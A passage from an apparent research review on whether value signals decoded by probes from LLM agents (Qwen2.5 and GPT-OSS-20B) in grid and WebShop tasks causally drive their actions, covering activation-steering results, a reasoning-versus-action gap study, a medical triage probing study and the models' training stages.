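The scaled probe edit had little effect in any layer. The larger edit in the probe's direction shifted choices towards the favoured action in some layers, but with no consistent pattern across the tasks. NVT produced this shift more consistently, mainly in the later layers. Neither the shuffled nor the random edits reliably did the same, so the direction of the edit mattered as well as its size. This is more specific evidence than the loss of accuracy after zeroing "value neurons", because the researchers predicted which action should become more likely.

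But NVT may work by changing something other than value. When a square changes from free to blocked, the difference in activations also includes changes in the model's representation of the map and possibly in its preferred move. Adding that difference back could make the model act as if a path were blocked, or it could directly raise the score of another move, which is more likely in the late layers. The striatum studies had the same problem separating value from policy, and shuffled and random edits can't resolve it. Researchers could fit the same equation to changes in the model's action probabilities and test whether NVT does better than the resulting edit.

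The edits were also very large. In the grid, both Qwen models were edited at a strength of 12.5, which was meant to widen the gap in value between two moves by 12.5 steps. On an empty 5 by 5 grid, the values of two moves differ by at most 2. If a model's choices normally depended on this signal, a much smaller edit might be enough to change them.

### Steering during whole episodes

Luo and colleagues also ran the agents with a program that used the probe to pick an action, then used NVT to push the model towards it. The outcome below is the success rate in the grid and the average reward in WebShop.

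| Task and model | Episodes | Outcome | Runs with loops | Decisions changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, Qwen2.5-7B | 100 | 0.14 → 0.30 | 85% → 64% | 24.2% |
| Grid, GPT-OSS-20B | 100 | 0.58 → 0.64 | 43% → 38% | 16.9% |
| Grid, Qwen2.5-32B | 100 | 0.59 → 0.68 | 41% → 32% | 37.3% |
| WebShop, Qwen2.5-7B | 671 | 0.473 → 0.501 | 7.2% → 6.1% | 42.3% |
| WebShop, GPT-OSS-20B | 503 | 0.417 → 0.458 | 15.5% → 14.9% | 16.5% |
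| WebShop, Qwen2.5-32B | 454 | 0.358 → 0.452 | 2.0% → 1.8% | 55.1% |

Every outcome improved, although GPT-OSS-20B gained only six maps in the grid, which could be chance. The researchers tested shuffled and random edits only on single decisions, not in these full runs, so the grid gains might not depend on the specific edit used. The grid prompt contains no record of earlier moves, so an agent that always takes its most probable move will repeat a loop until time runs out if it returns to a square without having discovered anything new. Any disturbance that varied from step to step might break the loop.

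When the model chose a move into a known obstacle or off the grid, the program also replaced it with the probe's top choice, so the probe sometimes controlled the agent directly. It is unclear whether the unsteered runs had the same replacements. Even with these replacements and a probe that was right about 98% of the time, Qwen2.5-7B reached the goal on only 30% of maps, so NVT evidently had limited control over the model's moves.

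The result for Qwen2.5-32B in WebShop is the most convincing. Few of its runs contained loops to begin with, so escaping from loops cannot explain the higher reward. Part of the gain may have come from making fewer invalid actions, which fell from 9.7% to 6.2%. The rest of the gain suggests that the probe ranked products usefully and that NVT could make the model act on that ranking. This doesn't show that the unmodified model uses such a ranking, because an outside program read the value and applied the edit.

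### When the model reasons before acting

GPT-OSS-20B writes out its reasoning before it acts, so its decision may change after the point where the probe reads its activations. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tracked the model's decision in a fully visible grid with a key and a locked door. They interrupted the reasoning at many points and made the model choose a move. The probability of the move it eventually made averaged 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning and 0.92 in the last quarter.

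They inferred values differently, by fitting a linear function of the activations to the agent's own moves. This function predicted only 29.2% of new moves from activations before the reasoning and 45.2% from activations after it, compared with about 25% for guessing among four directions. The same method worked substantially better when they fitted it to the optimal moves. The activations therefore contained more usable information about the optimal moves than about the agent's own, as we would expect if a probe can find good decisions that the model itself does not make.

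When Okcu and colleagues added a sentence to the model's written reasoning asserting that its second choice was correct, the model switched to that choice in 62.5% of cases where it had been at least 95% confident, and in all cases where its confidence was below 70%. Adding a direction associated with an action to the activations of the last 12 reasoning tokens produced the intended move in only 3.6% of cases, the same rate as a random direction. Replacing those activations with ones from another decision redirected the move in 20.8% of cases. The researchers caution that other edits might work better, so the model may still use the information in these activations.

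*Interpretability without actionability* (2026) describes a similar mismatch in medical triage. A probe on a Qwen model distinguished hazardous from benign cases with an AUC of 0.982, but the model detected only 65 of 144 hazards. These figures are not directly comparable, since a model could rank every case correctly and still miss hazards if its alarm threshold were too high. The most effective steering method corrected 19 of the 79 missed hazards and disrupted 4 of the 65 correct detections.

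### How the three models were trained

The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) describes three stages after pretraining, none of which trained the policy to predict return. The models first imitated more than a million example answers. They then trained on about 150,000 pairs of good and bad answers with direct preference optimization, which raises the probability of the good answer relative to the bad one. The last stage was GRPO, in which a separate model scored eight answers per question. The report's "critic model" only helped filter the example answers.

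OpenAI has disclosed less about how it trained GPT-OSS-20B. *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) mentions supervised fine-tuning and "a high-compute RL stage", and the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) compares the RL techniques to those used for OpenAI's o3. Neither names the algorithm, so it is unknown whether training used a critic.

So the decodable values in the Qwen models did not come from a critic's gradients. They could come from pretraining, from later training stages or from the probe itself. Luo and colleagues did not test the pretrained versions, which could have narrowed down the source.

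The published accounts also don't mention training on this grid or on WebShop, so the models may never have received rewards that would strengthen a connection between these values and their actions. The Sokoban network, in which the strength of a plan did affect the choice of route, was trained on the same puzzle it was tested on. A closer comparison would train Qwen2.5-7B on the grid with GRPO and repeat the measurements. If training improved the policy mainly by making it follow a ranking that was already decodable, small NVT edits should affect its moves more than they did before training.
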